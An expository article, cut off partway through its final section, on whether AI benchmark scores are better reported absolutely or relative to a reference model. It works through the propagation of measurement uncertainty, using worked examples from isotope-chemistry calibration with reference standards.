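# Reporting AI benchmark scores absolutely or relative to a reference model, and what measurement error says about the choice

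## What absolute and relative scores are, and how errors combine

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They publish either the model's own score, such as 75% correct, or its performance relative to another AI model, called the reference model. The two forms carry different measurement errors, so a reader who compares results from several labs can go wrong in different ways with each.

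Suppose that lab A reports its new model as 5 points above a reference model R1, and lab B reports its own as 3 points above another reference model, R2. A buyer or a regulator wants to know which of the two new models is better. The published numbers do not settle it. The lead of A's model over B's is

5 − 3 + (R1 − R2),

where R1 and R2 stand for the reference models' scores. If the reference models are equally good, A's model is 2 points ahead. If R2 is 5 points better than R1, B's model is 3 points ahead. Somebody has to measure the gap between the reference models. Such a measured gap is a link, and it has an error of its own.

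If the labs had published 75% and 78% instead, the buyer could subtract to get a 3-point difference. But each lab wrote its own prompts, chose its own settings and perhaps graded the answers its own way, and these choices may account for some unknown part of the difference.

### Absolute and relative reporting

A score is a number that sums up how well a model did on a benchmark. It may be the percentage of questions the model answered correctly or, in safety testing, the violation rate, which is the share of prompts on which the model did something the test forbids. Absolute reporting gives that number as the lab measured it. Relative reporting gives a number that compares the model with a reference model, and labs calculate it in several ways.

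| Relative form | How a lab computes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | Model's score minus the reference model's | 75% against 70%: "+5 points" |
| Ratio | Model's score divided by the reference model's | Violation rate of 4% against 8%: "half the violations" |
| Win rate | Share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to the reference model's | 58 of 100 prompts: "58%" |
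| Position between two anchors | Distance above the lower anchor, as a share of the distance between the anchors | Anchors at 40% and 90%, model at 75%: "0.7" |

An anchor is any object whose assigned value fixes a measurement scale. It is a reference standard in a chemistry laboratory and a reference model in AI evaluation. The method in the last row of the table resembles calibrating a laboratory instrument with two standards.

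A reader who has all the absolute scores can compute the difference, the ratio and the position between anchors. The reverse does not work, since "+5 points" could mean 75 against 70 or 35 against 30. Win rates are a separate kind of data. They come from a judge, either a person or another AI model, who compares two answers side by side, and they can't be computed from two models' percentage scores. A win rate therefore means little until the reader knows the judge and the opponent. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on an open recipe for training language models, reports that NVIDIA published win rates for two models on the benchmark Arena-Hard v2 without naming the judge or the opponent, so they are not on the same scale as the win rates from Rufus-Air's own tests.

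In practice, readers use absolute scores to make relative comparisons. A lab prints its new model's scores beside those of its rivals, and readers subtract one from the other. Whether this is fair depends on where the rivals' scores came from. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 release reports for open-weight models and found that only 8 had rerun the rival models under one setup. The *Rufus-Air* team took its publicly reported scores from model cards, other labs' reports and leaderboards, and told readers that the table did not compare models under a common setup.

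An "absolute" benchmark score is also less absolute than a temperature. Temperature scales rest on physical fixed points such as the freezing point of water. Percent correct has a fixed minimum and maximum, but every score in between depends on which questions the benchmark includes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast with temperature in a review of 210 safety benchmarks, only 38% of which explicitly ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard.

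A score on a single benchmark can mean either benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the set, or generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

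"Absolute" is a matter of degree. A percentage is relative to a question set and a test setup, and it counts as absolute only because no other model's score is used to calculate it. The word "benchmark" itself comes from a relative measurement. Surveyors used it for a groove in a surface that served as the reference point for measuring elevations (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

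### The law of propagation of uncertainty

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard rule for how errors combine when measured values are added, subtracted or divided. It uses the standard uncertainty u, a standard deviation describing how far a measured value may lie from the true one. According to NIST's *Combining uncertainty components*, if the errors roughly follow a normal distribution, the true value lies within one standard uncertainty of the measured value with about 68% confidence. For two standard uncertainties, the confidence is about 95%.

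The rule is the law of propagation of uncertainty. Its usual source is the guide of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, JCGM (2008). For a result y that someone calculates from two measured values x₁ and x₂, the law is:

u²(y) = c₁²·u²(x₁) + c₂²·u²(x₂) + 2·c₁·c₂·ρ·u(x₁)·u(x₂)

Each c is a sensitivity coefficient, the amount y changes when that input rises by one unit. The symbol ρ is the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. The product ρ·u(x₁)·u(x₂) is their covariance.

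For a sum, both coefficients are 1:

u²(x₁ + x₂) = u²(x₁) + u²(x₂) + 2ρ·u(x₁)·u(x₂)

Say a lab adds up a model's points on two tests, with standard uncertainties of 3 and 4 points. If the errors are independent, they will often partly offset each other, and the total has a standard uncertainty of √(9 + 16) = 5 points. If they are perfectly positively correlated, they never offset each other, and the standard uncertainty is 3 + 4 = 7 points.

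Leaving out the covariance can cause a large error. In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and then connects the ten in series. All ten carry the standard's error, so the 10,000-ohm chain is uncertain by 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent would give 0.32 ohm, about a third of the correct uncertainty.

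For a difference, the second coefficient is −1 and the covariance term changes sign:

u²(x₁ − x₂) = u²(x₁) + u²(x₂) − 2ρ·u(x₁)·u(x₂)

If a model scores 75% and a reference model scores 70%, each with a standard uncertainty of 2 points, and their errors are independent, the 5-point difference has a standard uncertainty of √(4 + 4), or about 2.8 points. This is larger than the uncertainty of either score. If the errors are correlated, the uncertainty of the difference falls to 2 points at ρ = 0.5 and to zero at ρ = 1.

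For example, if a bathroom scale reads a kilogram too heavy, two people who use it both get a wrong weight, but the difference between their weights is right because subtraction cancels the shared error. If they use separate scales with unrelated faults, the difference includes both errors, which add up if one scale reads heavy and the other light. JCGM attributes correlated errors, like those from the single scale, to a shared instrument, standard or reference value.

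For a ratio y = x₁/x₂, the same formula holds for relative uncertainties, that is, each uncertainty as a fraction of its own value:

(u(y)/y)² = (u(x₁)/x₁)² + (u(x₂)/x₂)² − 2ρ·(u(x₁)/x₁)·(u(x₂)/x₂)

Suppose a new model has a violation rate of 4% with a standard uncertainty of 0.8 points, and the reference model has a rate of 8% with a standard uncertainty of 1.2 points. The relative uncertainties are 20% and 15%, and if the errors are independent they combine to 25%. The ratio of the two rates is therefore 0.5, with a standard uncertainty of about 0.13. Within two standard uncertainties, the new model's violation rate could be between a quarter and three quarters of the reference model's.

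Some shared errors don't cancel in a ratio. If a grader wrongly flags 2 extra answers in every 100, whichever model wrote them, rates of 4% and 8% become 6% and 10%. The difference is still 4 points, but the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.6. An error that multiplies both rates by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged but multiplies the difference by that factor. The law is exact for sums and differences but only a first-order approximation for ratios and other curved functions, and JCGM calls for extra terms where the curvature is significant.

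### The four parts of a reading

To apply this arithmetic to benchmark scores, one has to list where their errors come from. NIST's *Law of Propagation of Uncertainty* counts differences between observers, instruments, samples, laboratories and days among the inputs of a measurement, alongside the physical quantities. For AI evaluation, a workable list is short. The reading that one lab gets for one model is

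reading = true score + lab effect + lab-by-model effect + sampling error.

A model's true score is the score it would get under an agreed test setup on an unlimited supply of questions like the benchmark's. The setup is a convention, and without one nobody could say which of two labs reporting different scores is wrong.

The lab effect is the shift that a lab's prompts, tools, settings and grading give to all the models it tests, and τ is its standard deviation across labs. Grading alone can change scores substantially. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) describes an experiment that paired the prompts of several safety benchmarks with one another's scoring methods. The estimated unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scorers when the prompts were fixed, and 9.9 points across prompt sets when the scorer was fixed. The choice of scorer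 mattered least for prompts that their makers had filtered for specific, checkable answers. These figures compare whole scoring methods, so two labs that both use a benchmark's official scorer should differ by less.

Published scores also differ between organizations. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of the groups. Sampling error presumably explains some of that. But only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so nearly all pairs lack the second score needed to estimate the lab effect.

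Part of a lab's effect on scores differs from model to model. For example, a prompt format may suit one model better than another. Subtracting a reference model's score does not remove this lab-by-model effect, which has standard deviation ω. In *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of 12 models on multiple-choice benchmarks, which of the top two models came first depended on which of the 24 test configurations was used. A shift common to all models would not have changed their order. The models were fairly small (3 to 70 billion parameters), and the paper does not claim that effects of this size carry over to frontier systems, or that they exceed sampling error.

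Sampling error, with standard deviation σ, comes from the finite set of questions and the randomness of the answers. For a proportion p correct on n independent questions,

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 70% on 500 questions has a sampling error of σ = √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points, and a 95% range from roughly 66% to 74%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. In the opening case, if R1 and R2 are equally good, A's model leads by 2 points. That lead is no larger than the sampling error of one such score, and the comparison depends on at least four scores.

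The formula suits generalized accuracy. NIST points out that it overstates the error for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are then fixed rather than drawn at random.

When two models answer the same questions, their sampling errors are correlated, because an easy set of questions raises both scores. For a pair of models, ρ is only this correlation. The lab effect also shifts both scores in the same direction, but it has a separate term. This follows JCGM's advice to enter a common influence as a separate input, which removes the correlation it caused from the remaining errors.

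### How little of this AI evaluation uses

Calibration laboratories routinely record how uncertainty accumulates between a reference and a result, and they call this traceability. *Metrological Traceability*, by Possolo, Bruce and Watters, defines it as a documented chain of calibrations from a result back to a reference, each adding uncertainty.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sees hardly any metrology in AI and says AI results largely can't be compared. Yu and colleagues found that few safety benchmarks attempt traceable calibration. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, includes precise and repeatable measurement of AI risk as an open research area.

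Ordinary error bars are scarce too. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, and 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Analytical chemists measure a method's noise before they set a pass mark. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports searching for an earlier case of anyone doing this for a pass-or-fail test that relies on a language model, and finding none.

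The labs' own error estimates therefore give little help to the buyer with two incompatible claims. Whether absolute scores would have been better, or relative scores are safer even when the reference models differ, depends on the sizes of σ, τ and ω, on ρ, and on whether anyone has measured the link between R1 and R2 with a small enough standard uncertainty, λ.

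## How calibration against reference standards carries error into a result

Isotope chemists have dealt with a version of the buyer's problem for decades. Isotopes are atoms of one element that differ in mass, and the ratio of heavy to light atoms in a sample can help to show where a specimen came from or at what temperature a mineral formed. A mass spectrometer, the instrument that measures these ratios, distorts them, but it distorts a sample and a reference material in nearly the same way. Laboratories therefore divide one measured ratio by the other and publish the relative difference, which they call a delta value:

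δ = R(sample)/R(reference) − 1

Delta values are in per mil (‰), or thousandths. A value of −5‰ means the sample's ratio is 0.5% lower than that of the reference material. This is relative reporting, with a powder or water standard in place of the reference model.

### Calibration with two standards

Suppose a thermometer reads 2 degrees in melting ice and 92 degrees in boiling water. Subtracting 2 from every reading corrects the reading in ice but leaves the one in boiling water at 90 degrees. Correcting both readings requires both standards. If the thermometer reads 47 in another liquid, that is halfway between 2 and 92, so the liquid's temperature is halfway between 0 and 100 degrees, at 50.

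Isotope laboratories do the same with two reference materials. Gröning (2023), in *Some pitfalls in the uncertainty evaluation of isotope delta reference materials*, gives the usual formula:

δ(sample) = δ₁ + (δ₂ − δ₁)·(w − w₁)/(w₂ − w₁)

Here w, w₁ and w₂ are the raw readings for the sample and the two standards, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the assigned values on the standards' certificates. Each of these five inputs has an error.

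The fraction (w − w₁)/(w₂ − w₁) is the sample's position between the anchors. If s stands for this fraction, the formula becomes a weighted average:

δ(sample) = (1 − s)·δ₁ + s·δ₂

An error of 1‰ in δ₂ shifts the result by s‰, and the same error in δ₁ shifts it by (1 − s)‰. Errors in the standards' readings have these same weights with the opposite sign, since a standard that reads too high makes the sample look too low. If the five errors are independent, the law of propagation gives

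u²(δ(sample)) = g²·[u²(w) + (1 − s)²·u²(w₁) + s²·u²(w₂)] + (1 − s)²·u²(δ₁) + s²·u²(δ₂)

The factor g = (δ₂ − δ₁)/(w₂ − w₁) stretches readings onto the calibrated scale. It is 100/90 for the thermometer and close to 1 for an instrument that needs little correction.

If the laboratory measures the sample and both standards n times and averages the readings, the three terms in square brackets shrink to 1/n of their size. The two terms from the assigned values stay the same, because every repeat uses the same certificates. If the assigned δ₂ is 0.02‰ too high, it is too high by that amount in every run.

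Suppose each reading has a standard uncertainty of 0.05‰, each assigned value has a standard uncertainty of 0.02‰, g is 1, and the sample lies midway between the anchors. Measuring everything once gives a result with a standard uncertainty of 0.063‰. Ten repeats reduce it to 0.024‰ and a hundred to 0.015‰, but no number of repeats can reduce it below 0.014‰.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to approach such a floor when it calibrated GRESP (Greenland Summit Precipitation), a water standard, against two standards whose assigned values were each uncertain by 0.02‰. With those standards, the uncertainty of GRESP's value could have been about 0.015‰ at best. According to Gröning, the agency made more than 5,000 analyses over nearly ten years, using more than ten instruments or methods, and ended with an uncertainty of 0.04‰. The instruments had their own biases that the calibration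 did not remove, much like the lab-by-model effect in AI evaluation.

Some chemists have published uncertainties below the floor set by their reference standards. Gröning rechecked ten data sets from seven publications on new reference materials and found that the stated uncertainties were much too small in four of them. For one caffeine standard, the published figure was 0.04‰ and the recalculated one was 0.11‰. Gröning could not establish the cause without the raw data, but averaging results from several laboratories as if all their errors were independent would produce figures of this kind. The proposed remedy is simple when all the laboratories use the same standards. It averages the other errors first, then adds the uncertainty in the standards' assigned values once at the end.

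### Between the anchors and beyond them

The effect of a sample's position is easiest to see when all three readings have the same standard uncertainty σ, g is 1 and the assigned values are exact. Then

u²(δ(sample)) = σ²·[1 + s² + (1 − s)²]

The bracket is the variance factor, in which the 1 comes from the sample's own reading and the other two terms come from the standards. The last column of the table gives the uncertainty that remains after unlimited repeats if each assigned value has an independent standard uncertainty a.

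| Position of the sample | Variance factor | Standard uncertainty from one set of readings | Floor from the assigned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway (s = 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.22σ | 0.71a |
| At either anchor (s = 0 or 1) | 2 | 1.41σ | 1.00a |
| Half a gap beyond the second anchor (s = 1.5) | 3.5 | 1.87σ | 1.58a |
| One gap beyond it (s = 2) | 6 | 2.45σ | 2.24a |
| Two gaps beyond it (s = 3) | 14 | 3.74σ | 3.61a |

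Midway between the two standards, the result contains half of each standard's error, and the halves often partly cancel. At either standard, only that standard's error affects the result, which is as uncertain as a difference between two readings. Beyond the standards, an error in either one tilts the calibration line, and the resulting error grows the further out the sample lies.

The floor in the last column can be too low. Gröning points out that all stable-isotope reference materials descend from the same few primary ones, so their assigned values share some error. If both anchors were wrong by the same amount, every sample would be wrong by that amount too, wherever it lay on the scale.

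The same arithmetic applies to a model's position between two reference models. The model at position 0.7 in the earlier example had anchors at 40% and 90%. If each of the three scores has an independent sampling error of 2 points, the variance factor is 1.58 and the error is 2.5 points, or 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1. With anchors at 40% and 65%, a new model at 90% has a position of 2.0, and the error is 4.9 points, or 0.2 on that scale. A lab that has just trained its best model so far will often be in this second situation, because its older models make convenient anchors.

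With a single anchor, the result is δ₁ + w − w₁, and its variance factor is 2 however far away the sample lies. But a single anchor can't correct a stretch in the scale. If hot oil reads 182 on the faulty thermometer, subtracting 2 gives 180 degrees, whereas the two-point calibration gives 200. A second anchor removes this bias, which grows with distance from the first anchor, but adds some noise. Copelen, Brand and colleagues report in *Consistency of Δ 13 C Measurements Improved* that anchoring the carbon isotope scale with two reference materials made measurements 39% to 47% more consistent, though their second anchor later turned out to be unstable.

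### Several anchors and many laboratories

With more than two anchors, or several readings of each, a single line will generally not pass through every point. The usual solution is a least-squares fit, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared gaps between the anchors' readings and the line. For N anchor readings at known positions xᵢ with average x̄, and with g again equal to 1, the fit adds the following variance to the result of a sample at position x:

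σ²·[1/N + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

With one reading at 0 and one at 1, this reduces to σ²·[s² + (1 − s)²], the part of the two-point formula that comes from error in the standards. The added error is smallest at the average position of the anchor readings, where it is σ/√N. It grows with distance from that average, but more slowly if the anchors are far apart.

Chemists have tested this kind of error model on a large scale in clumped-isotope thermometry. The method measures how often heavy carbon and heavy oxygen atoms bond to each other in a carbonate mineral, written Δ47, and uses this to estimate the temperature at which the mineral formed. Laboratories' published Δ47 values for the same reference carbonates differed by up to 0.053‰, but climate research needs agreement to 0.01‰ or better. In *InterCarb*, Bernasconi, Daëron and colleagues (2021) therefore had 22 laboratories measure seven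 carbonates on 25 mass spectrometers, 5,329 analyses in all. They treated three of the carbonates as anchors and the other four as unknowns.

The raw reading in this method depends on Δ47 and also on δ47, which reflects the sample's overall content of heavy isotopes:

raw reading = a·Δ47 + b·δ47 + c

The coefficient a describes a stretch of the scale, b a slope that comes from background currents in the detector, and c an offset. All three can change between measurement sessions. For each session, the analyst estimates them with a least-squares fit to the anchors' readings, then solves the equation for the Δ47 of each unknown.

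The error of an unknown has two independent parts. The sample's own error comes from noise in its readings and shrinks as the laboratory repeats them. The standardization error comes from the uncertainty of a, b and c and shrinks only with more anchor readings. Because two properties affect the reading, the three anchors form a triangle on a chart of Δ47 against δ47. The standardization error is smallest at the centre of the anchor readings and rises steeply outside the triangle. Most earlier studies in this field had published only the sample's own error. The full error is typically 1.5 times as large, and in extreme cases 3.5 times.

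The InterCarb results followed this pattern. The laboratories' averages had a standard deviation of 0.011‰ for the two unknowns inside or nearest the triangle, 0.018‰ for the third and 0.024‰ for the fourth, a synthetic carbonate far outside the triangle. Bernasconi and colleagues then divided each laboratory's deviation from the overall average by its stated uncertainty and checked whether the results followed a standard bell curve. The fit was poor when the uncertainties included only the samples' own errors (p = 0.003, so chance would produce a fit this poor about three times in a thousand) and acceptable when they also included the standardization errors (p = 0.19).

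The test detected no lab effect beyond what noise in the samples and anchors explains, even though the laboratories had used different acid temperatures, preparation lines and types of mass spectrometer. It could have missed a small effect, though. The team had also removed one possible source of disagreement by processing all the raw data with a single program, so laboratories that used their own software might have agreed less well.

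Much of the agreement probably depended on treating samples and anchors alike. Many laboratories had calibrated their instruments with specially prepared carbon dioxide, which does not go through the acid reaction that releases gas from a carbonate. These gas standards can correct distortions from the spectrometer but not from the acid reaction, while InterCarb's carbonate anchors go through both steps and so can correct for both.

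Even these anchors were originally assigned values by a single laboratory that treated its materials unequally, with heated gases and carbonates reaching the spectrometer through different capillaries. When ten laboratories redetermined the values in 1,819 analyses, two of the anchors rose by 0.035‰ and 0.040‰, which meant that results calibrated with the old values had carried the error. Bernasconi and colleagues suspect that the heated gases had partly re-equilibrated on their way to the detector.

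Vogl, Rienitz and colleagues (2022), in *Scale Conversion and Uncertainty Calculations in Isotope Delta Measurements*, show how large the errors from unequal treatment can be. In their example, a laboratory compares lithium from a battery cathode with a lithium standard. The noise in the readings alone would make the result uncertain by about 0.02‰. But the laboratory also has to dissolve the sample and separate it chemically, and some other material may remain in it. Including estimates for these steps, the instrument's background and drift, and unevenness in the standard raises the uncertainty to 0.32‰. Several of these estimates rest on expert judgement, but even if they were double what they should be, an error bar based on the readings alone would be far too short.

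The error model also helps a laboratory plan its measurements. If most samples lie near one anchor, the laboratory should measure that anchor often and the others just enough to determine the line. Bernasconi and colleagues advise spending about half of all analyses on standards. Anchors with extreme values enlarge the triangle, but the straight-line equation may no longer hold over the wider range.

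A laboratory can reduce standardization error further by fitting all its sessions together. An unknown sample must have the same true value in every session, even if nobody knows that value, so its repeated readings help show how the instrument changed. For one InterCarb laboratory with four sessions, the joint fit cut the standardization error of the most distant carbonate from about 0.010‰ to 0.006‰. The same approach works for AI models tested by several labs.

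### Why differences are more certain than the values themselves

Take two samples at position s = 2, measured in the same session with the same two standards. Each result has a variance of 6σ², of which 1σ² comes from the sample's own reading and 5σ² from the standards. The standards' error is identical in both results, so the errors of the two results have a correlation of 5/6. By the rule for a difference, the variance is

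6σ² + 6σ² − 2·5σ² = 2σ²

The difference between the samples is therefore more certain than either value. An analyst who overlooked the correlation would calculate a variance of 12σ² and overstate the standard uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.4.

The cancellation is complete only for samples at the same position. The variance of the difference between samples at positions s and t is σ²·[2 + 2(s − t)²], because an error in the slope of the calibration line affects the two results by different amounts. Errors in the assigned values also cancel for similar samples and partly remain for dissimilar ones.

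In a simulation of clumped-isotope measurements, raising the number of readings per anchor standard from 2 to 16 made the values of two similar samples more certain, but not the difference between them. A laboratory that only wants to know which of two similar samples has the higher value can therefore run a short session with few standards, as long as it measures both samples in that session.

The correlation makes averaging less effective at reducing error. When a laboratory averages many samples from one session, the samples' individual errors tend to cancel, but the standardization error remains because all the samples share it.

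A shared error can also cancel between publications. The InterCarb team changed the assigned values of its anchors, but Bernasconi and colleagues expect only negligible changes in the temperatures calculated by earlier studies, provided that both the samples and the temperature calibration are recalculated with the new values. They advise comparing the temperatures directly between old and new studies.

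Correlated errors had confused the temperature calibrations themselves. Different groups had published different curves relating Δ47 to temperature. Daëron and Vermeesch (2023), in *Omnivariant Generalized Least Squares regression*, developed a fitting method that includes every correlation between the errors in the data, including those between samples that shared standards. With this method, the groups' data on the InterCarb scale agreed statistically, and a single curve fitted all 104 points. The result does not show that better statistics alone would have settled the dispute, because the groups' data also had to be on one scale.

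### Converting between laboratories with different anchors

If two laboratories use different anchors, their errors no longer cancel in this way, and a reader needs a link between the anchors. Vogl and colleagues work through such a case for magnesium. The international magnesium scale has its zero at a material named DSM3. A laboratory measures a sample against a newer reference material, ERM-AE143, and somebody else has already measured ERM-AE143 against DSM3:

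- sample against ERM-AE143: −1.656‰, with a standard uncertainty of 0.014‰
- ERM-AE143 against DSM3: −3.284‰, with a standard uncertainty of 0.013‰

It is tempting to add the two values. But a delta value is a ratio minus 1, and ratios multiply:

1 + δ(sample/DSM3) = [1 + δ(sample/ERM-AE143)]·[1 + δ(ERM-AE143/DSM3)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives the exact conversion:

δ(sample/DSM3) = δ(sample/ERM-AE143) + δ(ERM-AE143/DSM3) + δ(sample/ERM-AE143)·δ(ERM-AE143/DSM3)

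Vogl and colleagues report the result as −4.934‰, with a standard uncertainty of 0.020‰. Combining the rounded inputs gives √(0.014² + 0.013²), or 0.019‰. Either way, the link has raised the uncertainty by about 40% from 0.014‰.

Simple addition gives −4.940‰, which is off by 0.005‰, or a quarter of the standard uncertainty. The error is larger when the link is reported as DSM3 measured against ERM-AE143, which has a delta value of +3.295‰. The exact conversion then divides by 1.003295. Subtracting 3.295 instead gives −4.951‰, which is off by 0.016‰, more than three quarters of the standard uncertainty. The error grows with the delta values. For example, adding −100‰ and −10‰ gives −110‰, but the correct value is −109‰.

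Violation rates follow the same rule. If a model has 50% fewer violations than R1, and R1 has 25% fewer than R2, the model has 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 times as many as R2. That is 62.5% fewer, not the 75% that adding the two reductions would give. Differences in percentage points do add exactly if they all come from the same test.

A link adds less to a result's total uncertainty when the other uncertainties are larger. In another of Vogl and colleagues' examples, a laboratory measures a magnesium solution only once against ERM-AE143, with a standard uncertainty of 0.025‰. Converting the result to the DSM3 scale raises this only to 0.028‰, although the link is the same. A laboratory with precise measurements therefore has the most to gain from a better link. Vogl and colleagues advise measuring a laboratory's own standard more than ten times against the standard that defines the scale, because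 the error in that link enters every result the laboratory converts.

The link's error is the same in every conversion, so it nearly cancels when comparing two samples converted with the same link. If each sample has a standard uncertainty of 0.014‰ against ERM-AE143, and those errors are independent, the difference between the samples has a standard uncertainty of 0.020‰ on either scale. A comparison has to include the link's error only if one sample was converted with that link and the other was not.

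If nobody has measured the laboratory's own standard against DSM3, the laboratory can convert through a third material that others have measured against DSM3. The exact conversion still works, with one more multiplication or division, but each step adds the variance of its own measurement. If the links are independent and each has an uncertainty of 0.013‰, a sample's uncertainty grows from 0.014‰ to 0.023‰ after two links and 0.030‰ after four.

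### Anchors that drift or run out

All these calculations assume that the anchor stays the same, but physical standards get used up. Slides from BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, describe how this happened with carbon. The original standard of the 1950s, a carbonate from South Carolina known as PDB, ran out. The calcite NBS 19 replaced it, with a value defined as exactly +1.95‰, which kept the new scale numerically consistent with the old one. NBS 19 ran out too, and the value of its successor, IAEA-603, had to be measured. It is +2.46‰, with an uncertainty of 0.02‰.

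Even when a reference material's value is exact by definition, its grains and bottles differ slightly. Gröning criticizes studies that entered the standard NBS 19 in their calculations with no uncertainty.

The second carbon anchor, a lithium carbonate named LSVEC, failed in another way. In 2006 chemists set its value at exactly −46.6‰. According to Camin, Besic and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Isotope Reference Materials and Scale Definitions*, LSVEC absorbs carbon dioxide from the air, which makes its value less negative. The shift varied between bottles by up to 0.25‰, so no single correction can repair the old data. In 2017 the international commission for isotope abundances stopped recommending LSVEC for carbon.

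In the study behind the 2006 scale, one laboratory's value for LSVEC was far from the others'. The team attributed this to a bias in that laboratory and corrected for it. Gröning thinks that the LSVEC in the bottle had most probably already drifted, and that the correction shifted the published values of other materials. The team could not have told from the readings alone whether the laboratory was biased or the reference material had changed.

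Hélie, Adamowicz-Walczak and colleagues (2021), in *Discontinuity in the Realization of the Vienna Peedee Belemnite Carbon Isotope Ratio*, measured how far the error had spread by comparing existing reference materials with four newer carbonates from the IAEA. They found LSVEC at about −46.4‰, 0.2‰ from its official value. The bias in the other materials grew linearly with their distance from NBS 19, as the two-point formula predicts. A reference oil at −30.03‰ lies 0.66 of the way from NBS 19 to LSVEC, so its bias should be 0.66 × 0.20‰, or 0.13‰, which is the figure Hélie and colleagues give. For natural methane, near the LSVEC end, the bias reaches 0.20‰, ten times the World Meteorological Organization's target of 0.02‰ for such measurements.

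Their conversion from the old scale to the new is a straight line. The intercept has a standard uncertainty of 0.020‰, the slope has one of 0.0009‰ per ‰, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.8. At −46.6‰ the conversion adds a standard uncertainty of 0.029‰. Ignoring the correlation would give 0.046‰, so a published conversion should state the correlation along with the two uncertainties.

Experts at an IAEA meeting in January 2024 considered dropping one of the scales but decided to recognize both, Camin and colleagues report. NBS 19 alone defines VPDB. VPDB-LSVEC keeps the official value of LSVEC, although laboratories should no longer use the material. Values on the two scales differ by 0.14‰ to 0.30‰ near −45‰ and hardly at all near zero. The participants also agreed that any change to a scale's fixed points creates a new scale, which needs a new name. *How well do we know VPDB*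 has since compared four replacement carbonates and recommended values for each scale.

A reference model with public weights can't drift as LSVEC did, but one available only through its developer's online service can change without notice or disappear. Once it is gone, nobody can measure a new link to it.

Replacing an anchor adds uncertainty even when nothing goes wrong, because the new standard gets its value from measurements against the old one. Its uncertainty therefore combines the old standard's uncertainty with the error of the comparison. Gröning notes that uncertainties tend to grow with each generation as a result, and that laboratories that leave out the inherited part pass the omission on to later standards. Three wood standards from 2016 had published uncertainties of 0.01‰ to 0.02‰ because their makers had used an uncertainty of zero for LSVEC. Gröning's recalculation gives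 0.08‰ to 0.09‰. For ten food standards from 2020, recalculation raises the published uncertainties from 0.02‰ to 0.03‰ up to 0.05‰ to 0.07‰. But their makers had calibrated them partly with older standards whose own uncertainties were too low, and correcting those as well would roughly double the figures again.

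## An argument from isotope measurement for absolute values

Isotope laboratories publish delta values because most of an instrument's distortion cancels when they divide a sample's reading by a standard's. B. P. Datta, a radiochemist at the Variable Energy Cyclotron Centre in Kolkata, argues that this practice makes results worse, and that laboratories would agree far better if they published absolute isotope ratios. *Pros and cons of the technique of processing IRMS data* (Datta, 2011) makes this argument for carbon and oxygen. *Study of variations as desired-relative (δ), rather than absolute, differences* (Datta, 2014) works through hydrogen, and *Prospects of ratio and differential (δ) ratio based measurement-models* (Datta, 2015) gives a general formula. If the argument is right, it should matter to AI labs too, because a model's lead over a reference model is also a small difference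 between two similar numbers.

### Datta's reasoning

An absolute isotope ratio is the number of heavy atoms per light atom. The water standard VSMOW, which defines zero on the hydrogen scale, has about 155.76 atoms of heavy hydrogen per million atoms of ordinary hydrogen. A sample with 156 per million therefore has a delta value of 156/155.76 − 1, or 1.54‰.

The argument runs as follows:

1. An error means something only as a percentage of the value it belongs to.
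2. A delta value is a small difference between two nearly equal ratios, so its percentage error is large.
3. Converting the delta value back to an absolute ratio makes the percentage error small again.
4. Each additional standard requires another measurement and so adds error.
5. Laboratories' absolute ratios therefore agree more closely than their delta values.

The size of the effect is easy to derive. Let S be the sample's ratio and D the standard's. An error e in S is a fraction e/S of the ratio. The same error shifts the delta value by e/D, and since the delta value itself is (S − D)/D, this is a fraction e/(S − D) of it. Going from the absolute ratio to the delta value thus multiplies the percentage error by

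S/(S − D).

For the sample above, the factor is 156/0.24 = 650. It grows without limit as the sample approaches the standard, and Datta concludes that the delta value of such a sample may misrepresent it.

In the main example, two laboratories measure this sample against GISP, a Greenland water with about 126 heavy atoms per million. One measures the difference from GISP as 0.1% too high and the other as 0.1% too low. Both then convert their results to the VSMOW scale.

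| | True value | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta value against VSMOW | 1.541‰ | 1.732‰ | 1.350‰ | 17.5% |
| Absolute ratio, per million | 156.000 | 156.030 | 155.970 | 0.027% |

The scatter is the standard deviation of the two results as a percentage of the true value. Based on this evidence, Datta calls the absolute ratio about 650 times more accurate.

### The same disagreement with two divisors

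The two delta values differ by 0.38‰, and the two absolute ratios differ by 0.06 per million out of 156, which is also 0.38‰. The laboratories therefore disagree by the same amount in both rows of the table. The rows differ only because the first divides that disagreement by the sample's small distance from the standard, and the second divides it by the whole ratio.

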